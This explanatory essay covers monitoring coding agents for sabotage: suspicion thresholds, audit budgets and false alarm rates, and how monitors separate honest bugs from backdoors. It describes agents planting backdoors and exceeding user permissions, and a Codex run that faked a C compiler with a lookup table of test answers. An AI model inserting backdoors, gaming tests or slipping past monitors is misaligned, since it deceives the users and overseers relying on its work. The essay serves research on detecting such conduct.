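# Honest bugs and monitor false alarms in real codebases and in programming puzzles

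## How a monitor, a threshold and an audit budget work together

A coding agent is an AI system that uses tools to write and change code over many steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and outputs either text or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and starts the next step.

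Most of the code this loop produces is presumably honest, meaning that it was written with no aim other than the assigned task, whether or not it is correct. But an agent might insert a backdoor, a deliberate fault that makes the code misbehave when someone wants it to, because an outsider has tampered with the agent's instructions or because training has left it with aims that its users do not share. Agents can write far more code than people have time to read closely, so a developer worried about backdoors can first use a monitor, a model or program that reads an agent's code or actions and scores how suspicious they look. People then review the pieces with the highest scores.

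### What goes into a monitor and what comes out

Some monitors read only the finished change, meaning the lines an agent added to or removed from a project. Others read the record of the whole session. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, these records include the user's prompts, the agent's replies, and its file edits, shell commands and code searches. The collection has about 2 million tool calls, or more than a hundred per session on average.

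Giving a monitor more material does not always improve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's bare tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's prose and the tool outputs, partly because persuasive text from the agent could sway the verdict. When they put this material back, the monitor did worse on a test set of real actions in which the agent had exceeded what its user allowed. Edits to files inside the project skip the monitor because developers can review them later, so its verdicts mostly concern commands rather than code.

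Researchers commonly get a suspicion score by giving a language model the material and written instructions on what to look for, then asking for a few sentences of reasoning and a number. Higher numbers mean more suspicious material. Pramod and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and, for the models they run themselves, average five readings of each item.

A score of 7 from one monitor, or from one version of its instructions, may not mean the same thing as a 7 from another. Lohrbeer (2025), in *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring*, asked AI models to refactor code (rewrite it without changing what it does), told some of them to hide a backdoor in it, and compared the monitor's scores on 60 samples. With a plain prompt asking whether the code looked suspicious, the attacks generally scored higher than the honest samples, but the two groups overlapped considerably.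 A longer prompt with step-by-step reasoning and a checklist raised the scores and produced more false alarms.

### Scoring, flagging and auditing

The monitor gives each piece of work a suspicion score. The people in charge set a threshold and flag everything that scores above it. They choose the threshold so that the flagged work fits the audit budget, which is the number of items or hours of review they have capacity for. Auditors review the flagged work, and the rest goes into the project without human review.

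In symbols, let *s* be the suspicion score, *θ* the threshold, and *α* the largest share of honest work that the budget leaves room to audit. The aim is to

maximise P(*s* > *θ* | malicious) subject to P(*s* > *θ* | honest) ≤ *α*.

Pramod and colleagues pose the problem in nearly this form, but they also require the flag to come at the right moment in the session. They set *α* at 0.1. The constraint involves only honest work, so a developer can find *θ* without any examples of sabotage. The developer scores a sample of honest work and raises the threshold until few enough items score above it. The threshold therefore changes whenever the honest work changes.

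In an invented example, a monitor has scored twenty changes and the auditors have time to review three. The eighteen honest changes score 1.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.0, 3.4, 3.8, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.8 and 7.0. The two malicious changes score 6.4 and 8.6. A threshold of 6.0 flags both malicious changes and the honest one that scored 7.0, which is as many as the auditors can review.

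The false alarm rate, the share of honest work that the monitor flags, is then 1 in 18, or 5.6%. The catch rate, the share of malicious work that it flags, is 2 in 2. Precision, the share of flagged work that is malicious, is 2 in 3. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, write the catch rate as Pr(A | I), the probability of an alarm given an intrusion, and the false alarm rate as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm given no intrusion. In this notation, precision is Pr(I | A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, so it also depends on how rare malicious work is.

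If three of the honest changes belonged to a messier project, their scores might rise from 4.8 to 6.6, from 5.2 to 6.8 and from 5.8 to 7.4. The malicious changes keep the same scores.

| | Original scores, threshold 6.0 | Three honest scores raised, threshold 6.0 | Three honest scores raised, threshold 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes flagged | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| False alarm rate | 1/18 (5.6%) | 4/18 (22.2%) | 2/18 (11.1%) |
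| Catch rate | 2/2 (100%) | 2/2 (100%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Precision | 2/3 (67%) | 2/6 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |

With the threshold still at 6.0, six changes go to auditors who have time for three. To get back within budget, the auditors have to raise the threshold to about 6.9. The malicious change at 6.4, which used to rank third, now ranks sixth and goes through unread. The attack is no better than before, but measured safety (the share of malicious work that a test finds would be stopped at a given audit budget) has dropped from 100% to 50%, even assuming that auditors recognise sabotage whenever they read it.

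Working systems face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic runs a quick check on each command, then a slower check with written reasoning on whatever the quick one flags. The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the slower check lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are imprecise because the sample is small, but they changed in the expected direction. A flag blocks the command and makes the agent try another way, so a false alarm leads to a retry rather than work for an auditor.

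A false alarm rate also needs a unit. Pendleton and colleagues warn of this for network monitoring systems, where one analyst may count single packets and another may count whole flows of packets. For coding agents, the unit could be a tool call or a session. If a monitor flags 1% of honest tool calls, and the alarms are independent of each other, it will flag at least one call in about 67% of honest sessions of 110 calls (1 − 0.99^110).

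### AUROC and what it can hide

Researchers often compare monitors before choosing a threshold, using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5. The twenty scores above make 18 × 2 = 36 pairs of one honest and one malicious change. Before the three scores went up, the malicious change had the higher score in 35 of the pairs, for an AUROC of 0.97. Afterwards it did in 32, for an AUROC of 0.89. Although 0.89 is still fairly high, one of the two malicious changes gets through at a budget of three audits.

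Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) argue in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that AUROC is flawed because it puts equal emphasis on every threshold, and most thresholds are far from any that a practitioner would use. A security officer can investigate only the few most suspicious items in a day, and experts they consulted said that anti-virus engines can tolerate false alarm rates of about 1 in 10,000 or less. Yet the part of the curve below a false alarm rate of 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor that caught nothing below that rate and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. Given 10,000 honest changes, its users would have to audit about 100 of them before they reached the first malicious one.

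Real monitors show a milder form of this. Pramod and colleagues tested several on sessions in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Two of them had almost the same AUROC, 0.904 and 0.911, but at a false alarm rate of no more than 10%, the first caught 78% of the harmful sessions and the second caught 94%.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which offers medical guidance, finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when the event of interest is rare. On this view, AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, and the score's clinical usefulness has to be measured separately. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for spotting early cancerous changes in the gullet, is more critical, arguing that AUROC does not by itself reflect the burden of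 false alarms. This does not really contradict the 2024 guidance. Either way, a team with a fixed audit budget needs to know the catch rate at the false alarm rate its budget allows, which AUROC does not show.

### Puzzles and repository tasks

All these rates depend on which honest code a researcher gives the monitor. The simplest source is the programming puzzle, a short, self-contained problem with a full statement and tests, as in programming contests. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,000 puzzles gathered from contest and practice sites. In one of them, the task is to count the substrings of a string of digits that are even numbers. The statement specifies the exact input and required output, and an eight-line program solves the puzzle.

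A repository task is a change to an existing software project, usually across several files. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The AI system gets the complete codebase and a bug report or feature request, and must write a change that passes tests from the project. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds 242 tasks, called CropChat, from logs of developers working with coding agents.

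| | APPS puzzles (Hendrycks and colleagues) | SWE-bench tasks (Jimenez and colleagues) | CropChat tasks (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 293 words (mean), self-contained | 195 words (mean), a bug report or feature request | 348 words (median), pieced together from whole conversations |
| Length of solution | 18 lines (mean) | 33 lines in 1.7 files (means) | 411 lines in 8 files (medians), tests included |
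| Surrounding code | None, or a function header | 438,000 lines in 3,010 files (means) | An existing project, one of 61 |
| Tests | 21 per problem in the test set (mean), specific to the puzzle | 121 (mean), of which 9 check the requested change | 58% of the original changes touched no test file |

Puzzle solutions and repository changes can be similar in length. In SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 tasks, Lu and colleagues count a median of 7 changed lines outside the tests, which is less than an average puzzle solution. But the puzzle lacks the several hundred thousand lines of code around the repository change. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) presents longer tasks, which may take a professional hours or days, and the median change in its public part is 173 lines, including tests. CropChat's figure of 411 lines needs some caution because the set includes only work with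 between 100 and 5,000 changed lines outside the tests, which excludes the small edits that fill much of a programmer's day.

Repository tasks in benchmarks are more detailed than the requests people type. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) classified the information in 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* and found that 88% contained a statement of the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Developers supply some of the missing detail later. Of the tasks that Lu and colleagues rebuilt, 87.6% rely on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised in later messages. A monitor that gets only the opening request and the finished change would lack those requirements.

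Early safety tests of monitors used puzzles because they were easy to run and check. The first paper on AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if the AI system is working against them, used puzzles from APPS, with programs that Lohrbeer recalls as 50 to 100 lines long. A threshold from such a test suits a real project only if honest code there gets scores similar to those of honest puzzle code. If it scores higher, either the auditors receive more than they can read or some of the sabotage that the test counted as caught gets through. Whether the early results carry over therefore depends on whether honest puzzle code is a fair stand-in for honest real code.

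## Telling an honest bug from a harmless oddity and a backdoor

A researcher comparing honest puzzle code with honest real code must first decide which code is honest and which odd-looking pieces contain faults. An honest bug is a fault in honest code. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) cites a standard engineering glossary that defines a fault as "an incorrect step, process, or data definition in a computer program". A harmless oddity is honest code that looks unusual but does no damage, such as a redundant check or a roundabout route to the right answer. A backdoor differs from both because it is deliberate.

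Applying these definitions requires knowing what the code should do and why its author wrote it that way, and both can be hard to find out. Early monitor tests avoided this difficulty by looking only at how the code behaves.

### Defining a backdoor by behaviour

Under the behavioural definition, code is backdoored if it passes the tests but gives a different result from a reference program on some other input. If *f* is the submitted program, *r* the reference and *T* the set of tested inputs, then *f* is backdoored when

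*f*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) for every *x* in *T*, and *f*(*x*) ≠ *r*(*x*) for some permitted *x* outside *T*.

This definition works well for puzzles. A typical puzzle has one right output for each permitted input, so a program has a fault if its output ever differs from a correct program's. A researcher can prove the fault by running both programs on one input where they differ, without interpreting the code or guessing at motives. The definition also excludes failed attacks, because they never change the output.

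The definition ignores the author's intent, however, so an honest mistake that the tests miss also counts as a backdoor. Lohrbeer encountered this problem in the refactoring test he presented in March 2025, which used the behavioural definition from the first AI control paper. His honest agent received a program of up to 400 lines with its tests, and rewrote it. Automatic checks confirmed that the syntax was valid, that the original tests still passed and that the code had changed, since models sometimes returned the original. The attacking agent went through the same checks, but it also had to write a secret test that gave different results on the original and the rewritten program.

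The monitor gave a few honest samples a score of 8, and when Lohrbeer read the code, he found it suspicious too. He then had a model search the honest samples for a hidden failing test, as though it were trying to prove them backdoored. It found one for 41% of them.

That figure is rough, since the whole test had only 60 samples and a margin of error of at least ±12 percentage points. Lohrbeer had not yet sorted the differences by type, so some may be too slight to matter to any user. The monitor was also weak, correctly classifying about 25% of the attacking samples and 47% of the honest ones. The honest differences had a different distribution from the attackers', but he had not investigated why. He concluded that control research needs a stricter definition of a backdoor, one that requires a vulnerability and not just a change in behaviour.

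A larger experiment found the same problem at a lower rate. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up puzzle solutions, and to return a program unchanged if they could not alter it safely. Dristi and Dwyer then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs that met the puzzle's constraints. Of 1,265 rewritten APPS solutions, 406 behaved differently from the original, and 91 of those had passed every test supplied with the puzzle. If the 859 rewrites that matched the original also passed, then 91 of the 950 test-passing rewrites, or about 10%, were backdoored under the behavioural definition, although nobody had asked for a backdoor. The rate today is probably lower, because the six models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o, are much weaker than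 current ones.

Some of the gap between 10% and 41% may come from the programs, but the search method also matters. Lohrbeer's model could read each program and choose inputs to target its weak points, whereas generated inputs easily miss a fault that appears only in a rare case. One input can prove that two programs differ, and a search that fails to find one doesn't prove that they always agree. The measured share of honest code that meets the behavioural definition therefore depends partly on how thorough the search is.

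This affects false alarm rates because monitor tests usually label code by the instructions the agent received. A monitor that correctly applied the definition of a backdoor and detected every one of these behavioural differences would still have had a false alarm rate of 41% on Lohrbeer's honest samples.

### When the reference is one of several acceptable answers

For a repository task, the obvious reference is the change that the project's own developers made. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared the developers' changes with 877 plausible patches, which pass the benchmark's tests whether or not they are correct. Three coding agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, wrote these patches for SWE-bench Verified. The study dates from March 2025 and the agents solved only 53% to 62% of the tasks, so its error rates describe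 agents of that time, but it still helps show what a difference in behaviour means in a real project.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the tests in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something. They then showed a language model the agent's patch, the developers' patch and the surrounding code, and asked for a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests that fail at random. The model found a differentiating test for 260 patches, or 29.6%. This is a minimum, since a failed search does not prove that two patches behave alike.

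All 260 patches would have been wrong if these had been programming puzzles. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of them by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue statement did not specify the behaviour in which the two patches differed.

One undecided patch concerns matplotlib, a plotting library. Users could not save a figure to a file because Python could not store the figure's canvas, the object that draws it on screen. The agent's patch drops the canvas when saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is common practice for this kind of problem. The developers' patch keeps the canvas available after loading. The issue statement does not specify whether it should be, so the agent's version could be an honest bug or a harmless oddity.

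Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only because the developers had also made changes unrelated to the problem. For the other two, the test that revealed the difference used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour. In 13 of the 77 patches, the difference came from special-case handling that the agent had added and the developers had not, such as an extra safety check. These additions can make a program sturdier, but they can also be pointless or introduce a new fault.

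Older research on automatic program repair had the same problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of Java patches in which generated tests found differences in 16 of the 257 that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those labels were wrong, and the other six differences were false alarms, caused partly by invalid inputs and by quirks of the reference patches. Human judges don't always agree either. In another study the paper describes, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assigned to each patch, and all five gave the same verdict on only 118.

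Wang and colleagues estimated how many of the 877 patches were wrong by assuming that the 77 inspected patches were typical of the 260 that differed, which implies about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 failed the projects' own tests but had no differentiating test, bringing the total to 97, or about 11% of all plausible patches. Wu and colleagues caution that this extrapolation depends on the sampling assumptions. It also counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

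### An honest patch that skips a check

One of the patches that Wang and colleagues class as wrong changes SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy lets users create a point in the plane from two coordinates, but rejects imaginary coordinates. It uses the function `im()` to get a coordinate's imaginary part, and raises an error if that part isn't zero.

Users can also tell SymPy to leave expressions unevaluated. In this mode, `im(1)` returns an unevaluated expression instead of 0. Python treats that expression as true, so the check treats the coordinate as imaginary. A user reported that SymPy rejected the valid point (1, 2).

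The developers fixed the condition so SymPy now rejects a coordinate only if it can establish that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's agent left the faulty condition in place and put `if evaluate:` in front of it, so the check no longer runs when evaluation is off. This removes the reported error and passes the benchmark's tests, but SymPy now also accepts the point (*i*, 1), where *i* is the square root of −1.

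| | Before the fix | Agent's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), evaluation on | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| (1, 2), evaluation off | Wrongly rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| (*i*, 1), evaluation on | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| (*i*, 1), evaluation off | Rejected | Wrongly accepted | Rejected |

The setting has an ordinary use unrelated to imaginary numbers. Dhingra (2015) asked about it on SymPy's mailing list, in *Checking the flag value passed with calling*, and another user explained that it controls whether SymPy converts decimals in a point to exact fractions. Someone who turns evaluation off to keep the decimals is unlikely to expect SymPy to stop checking the coordinates.

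The patch is a backdoor by the behavioural definition, since it passes the tests and differs from the reference on (*i*, 1). It also looks a little like one, because any caller can turn off a validity check by changing a setting. More likely, the agent took the shortest way to make the reported error disappear, which would make the patch an honest bug, but a saboteur could have submitted the same line.

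### Defining a backdoor by intent

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines a backdoor as something that its maker deliberately puts into a system, without the user's knowledge, to compromise the system's security. Its four components are an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state, which is the access that the attacker gains. In the SymPy patch, the evaluation setting resembles a trigger and the skipped check resembles a payload, but there is no privileged state, since the caller ends up with only an invalid point in a geometry calculation. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes that a mechanism must meet three conditions to count as a backdoor, concerning intent, consent and access. The SymPy patch does not meet the access condition because it gives nobody access to anything.

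Some code leaves little doubt about intent. Thomas and Francillon analyse eleven real backdoors, all with explicit triggers. One, in a router, lets in any visitor whose browser identifies itself with a secret string. A programmer does not write such a comparison by accident, although manufacturers have described some backdoors as debugging features that they forgot to remove. Landwehr and colleagues classify flaws of this sort as intentional but non-malicious, meaning that the programmer added the feature deliberately without intending to weaken the system.

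Other backdoors take the form of ordinary bugs. A buffer overflow, for example, lets an overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory, and programmers often introduce such faults by accident. Thomas and Francillon conclude that a deliberate fault of this kind is technically indistinguishable from an accidental one. Landwehr and colleagues were more optimistic in 1994, because nobody is likely to write a Trojan horse (a program that poses as something useful while abusing its user's rights) by accident. Their argument is convincing for a whole malicious program, but much less so for a single faulty line.

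A 2003 attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel resembled an honest bug. Someone added two lines to a copy of the source code that seemed to return an error when a program used an invalid combination of options. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that the condition contained `= 0`, which sets the user's ID to zero, where a programmer would normally write `== 0`, which only checks whether it is zero. An ID of zero belongs to the root user, who may do anything on the machine, so any program that used this combination of options would have gained complete control.

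Programmers often confuse `=` with `==`, and the difference is easy to overlook. In Ladd's *Re: BK2CVS problem* (2003), a message on the kernel's mailing list, one developer admits that he missed the single equals sign. Another developer in the exchange noticed a clue to intent. The line after the error code kept it from having any effect, so the new code only changed the ID. Thomas and Francillon add that a project's change history can show when a suspicious line appeared and who added it, but they acknowledge that such evidence relies on human intuition and is not proof.

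Omissions give even fewer clues about intent. *Probe to Generate* (2026) examines a change to Django, a web framework, that altered how the function `escape()` formats text. A complete fix must also handle `urlize()`, which processes web addresses and depends on that format. A patch that doesn't handle `urlize()` still passes every test, because no test covers this use. An agent would submit the same code whether it overlooked `urlize()` or left it out on purpose.

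Researchers who test monitors write the agent's instructions, so they can count code as malicious if they told the agent to attack and as honest if they did not. This is a reasonable approximation, but it can mislabel code in both directions. An agent with honest instructions might have aims of its own, and Lohrbeer warned his audience not to assume that an honest model never inserts backdoors. An agent told to attack may also fail and write code that works correctly. Lohrbeer required his attacking agent to supply a secret test for this reason, so his malicious samples met both the definition based on intent and the one based on behaviour.

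### Defining a backdoor by harm

Lohrbeer calls for a definition based on vulnerability, which would focus on the damage the code could do rather than on the author's aims. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets something outside the system harm it. They also distinguish an active fault, which is causing an error, from a dormant one, which is not.

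A backdoor normally does no harm until someone uses it, and reviewers check code before release to find faults before anyone can exploit them. A definition that required actual harm would therefore exclude most of what a monitor is supposed to catch. It would exclude the Linux backdoor, for example, which was never in a released kernel, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*.

If we count potential harm, we include the Linux backdoor again, along with severe honest bugs. In 2014 Apple fixed a bug in the code its devices used to verify the identity of websites. A duplicated line, probably added by accident, made the program skip the final part of the check, so an impostor could pass as a genuine site. In one of the patches that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent also duplicated a line while fixing a bug in Django, but this only put duplicate entries in a list and did not open a security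 hole.

Landwehr and colleagues point out that an accidental flaw can be as dangerous as a malicious one if an intruder exploits it, so a team that wants secure software has good reason to look for both. But if researchers put both in the same category, they can't tell how well a monitor detects sabotage, because it might do well just by finding careless mistakes.

Restricting the definition to security also leaves out some sabotage. If an agent had planted the SymPy fault to corrupt someone's calculations, it would give the agent no access to anything, but it would still be a deliberate fault that makes the code misbehave when someone wants it to. A broader definition of harm would cover this case, but it requires knowing what users need from the software. Avizienis and colleagues note that a system can fail because its specification did not adequately describe what it was for. The matplotlib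 patch meets every requirement in the issue statement, but it could cause such a failure for anyone who needs the canvas after loading a figure.

| Case | By behaviour | By intent | By actual harm | By vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy patch | Backdoor | Honest bug | No known harm | Not a backdoor |
| matplotlib patch | Backdoor | Honest bug or harmless oddity | No known harm | Not a backdoor |
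| Linux lines of 2003 | Backdoor | Backdoor | Not a backdoor | Backdoor |
| Apple's duplicated line | Backdoor | Honest bug, if accidental | Depends on whether anyone exploited it | Backdoor |

The behavioural definition puts all four cases in one category, so it is a poor choice for repository tasks. Intent separates them best, and in an experiment the agent's instructions can be used to label intent. Whether a piece of honest code is a bug or an oddity is a separate question that depends on the requirements, and for many repository tasks nobody will be able to answer it.

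A monitor can look excellent or useless depending on the definition chosen. Suppose a monitor flagged all of the roughly 97 patches, out of 877, that Wang and colleagues estimate to be wrong, and no others. It would detect faulty code perfectly. But all 877 patches came from agents doing their assigned task, so if the monitor were meant to detect sabotage, every flag would be a false alarm. Its false alarm rate would be 11%, above the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues set.

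## How often honest code is wrong

A monitor can mistake an honest bug for a backdoor, so an alarm threshold chosen on puzzles will produce too many false alarms on real projects if honest repository changes contain more bugs than honest puzzle solutions. The two bug rates are hard to compare because some researchers count faulty solutions while others count faulty commits or failed tests. Most published rates are also minimums, because new test inputs reveal only the faults they trigger, and a project's history shows only the faults that someone noticed and fixed.

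### Puzzle solutions that pass their tests

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for bugs in puzzle solutions that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had already accepted. They took the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each of 106 problems, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375 programs. These came from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions released in 2021, so they were written by people, not AI systems.

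For each problem, a coding agent read the statement and one accepted solution, then wrote up to 50 inputs designed to expose mistakes. The agent saw neither AtCoder's own tests nor the programs under audit. Xie and colleagues ran every program on these inputs and compared its output with the answer that eight accepted solutions agreed on. For each problem, they also had a model write a checker that rejects inputs outside the stated limits, which programs don't have to handle.

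The inputs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, exposed 736 suspect programs. Seven gave results that did not repeat. For another 125, a larger vote among accepted solutions favored the suspect program's answer over that of the eight references, and 123 of these were for a single problem. Rounding differences explained 15 more. Of the remaining 589 programs, which make up 2.9% of the sample, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed.

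Four other agents went through the same process, and the five together found 906 buggy programs, or 4.4%. People rechecked 203 of the findings and overturned none. The 4.4% is a minimum, because Xie and colleagues dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs outside the stated limits, without checking whether valid inputs would also make them fail. They also didn't count programs that were only too slow. The sample is only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems, so neither bug rate is a rate for the whole site.

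In the same paper, several AI models made 1,964 attempts at 41 problems that Codeforces, another contest site, published between March and June 2026. Of these attempts, 596 compiled and passed the sample tests printed in the problem statements. Further test inputs exposed logic errors in 63 of the 596, or 10.6%. This is well above the AtCoder rate, but the AtCoder programs had passed the site's full set of tests, while the models' programs had passed only a few sample tests. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't show whether people or models make more mistakes.

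Wrong programs have long been able to pass weak tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's puzzle-solving system, estimates how often a program that passes a puzzle's tests is wrong. It calls this the false positive rate, which is unrelated to a monitor's false alarm rate. The rate was initially 62% in DeepMind's own puzzle collection. The researchers lowered it to 4% by altering existing inputs to create more tests and removing puzzles that still had too few. They also found many false positives in APPS.

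AlphaCode made many attempts at each problem, and every extra attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass the tests, so the 62% figure does not mean that 62% of ordinary puzzle solutions were wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* notes that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the rate. Still, a researcher who collects honest solutions to APPS puzzles and keeps those that pass cannot assume that nearly all of them are correct. Dristi and Dwyer's test-passing rewrites of APPS solutions had the same problem.

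### Larger programs and hidden tests

Contest problems are small by design, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build whole programs from a specification. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and rerun the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, such as joining two tables in a database. The hidden tests combine the same features, for example in one query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups. If *s*<sub>visible</sub> and *s*<sub>hidden</sub> are the shares of each set that a program passes, the gap is

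Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>hidden</sub>.

The unit here is a test, so a gap of 30 points does not mean that 30% of programs, or of lines, are faulty.

Most runs passed nearly all the visible tests at every task size, but the gap widened as programs got longer. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

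The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some of that fifth may have other causes. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the longer programs are about nine times as long. An agent building a large program therefore gets much less feedback per line, which could widen the gap even if it made mistakes at the same rate. The programming language may also contribute, since most of the short tasks are in Python and all of the long ones are in C or Go.

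Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued a high score on the visible tests instead of what the user wanted. But an agent that honestly tried to build a complete database and got the interaction between features wrong would produce the same gap, which would then measure honest bugs.

The programs mostly support this second reading. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a joined table contains. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues say this failure was not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified.

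In another experiment, the agents also saw tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on a C compiler, and hardly changed on several others. If the agents had simply been neglecting whatever the visible tests did not cover, the gap should have narrowed fairly consistently, so the combinations seem to have been hard to get right.

Another C compiler is a useful comparison because it wasn't built for this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a large suite of C programs as tests. On *SpecBench* it had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combine features, but it also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that tries to break out of a loop when there is no loop. The suite contained only valid programs, so none of the tests required the compiler to reject invalid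 ones.

At least one case was clearly cheating. On the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers there, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that selected among the agent's attempts chose this over a real compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The table is hard to call an honest bug, although nobody had told the agent to cheat.

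Ordinary failure probably explains most of the gap, so *SpecBench* is some evidence that larger honest programs fail in more ways that the visible tests miss. It is weaker evidence about repository tasks, because its agents built new programs instead of fitting their work into existing code.

### Changes that developers accepted

For existing projects, researchers can look at what happened after a change was merged. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 2,275 from people, matched by project and period. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it. All the projects were in Python and had at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

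To find bugs, researchers searched for later commits (recorded changes) whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix". The SZZ algorithm then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had last changed them. A pull request counted as bug-inducing if it contained at least one of those commits. The agents had a lower share of bug-inducing pull requests than people in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period, where it was still very small.

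This method has several weaknesses. A message containing "resolve", also a keyword, may not be about a bug. Leith (2026) points out in *Between the Commits* that SZZ can blame a commit that only reformatted the code. The data end in November 2025, within about a year of the agents' release, so bugs that take longer to surface had little time to appear. Most of these problems affect agents and people alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either group's rate.

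*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of commits that developers later reverted.

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

These revert rates are much lower than the share of commits with bugs, because developers usually fix a bug with a new commit instead of reverting the old one. OpenHands had more reverts per commit than humans did, but its median commit in a small sample added 52 lines, compared with 28 for humans. By this rough measure, OpenHands had fewer reverts per added line.

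Khosravani and Mockus also checked who made the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict, and the ratios for OpenHands and Aider were also well below one. This is evidence against the idea that agents introduce unusually many bugs. But it leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, which may be numerous, since about 55% of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned a fix, compared with 42% of human ones in the same projects.

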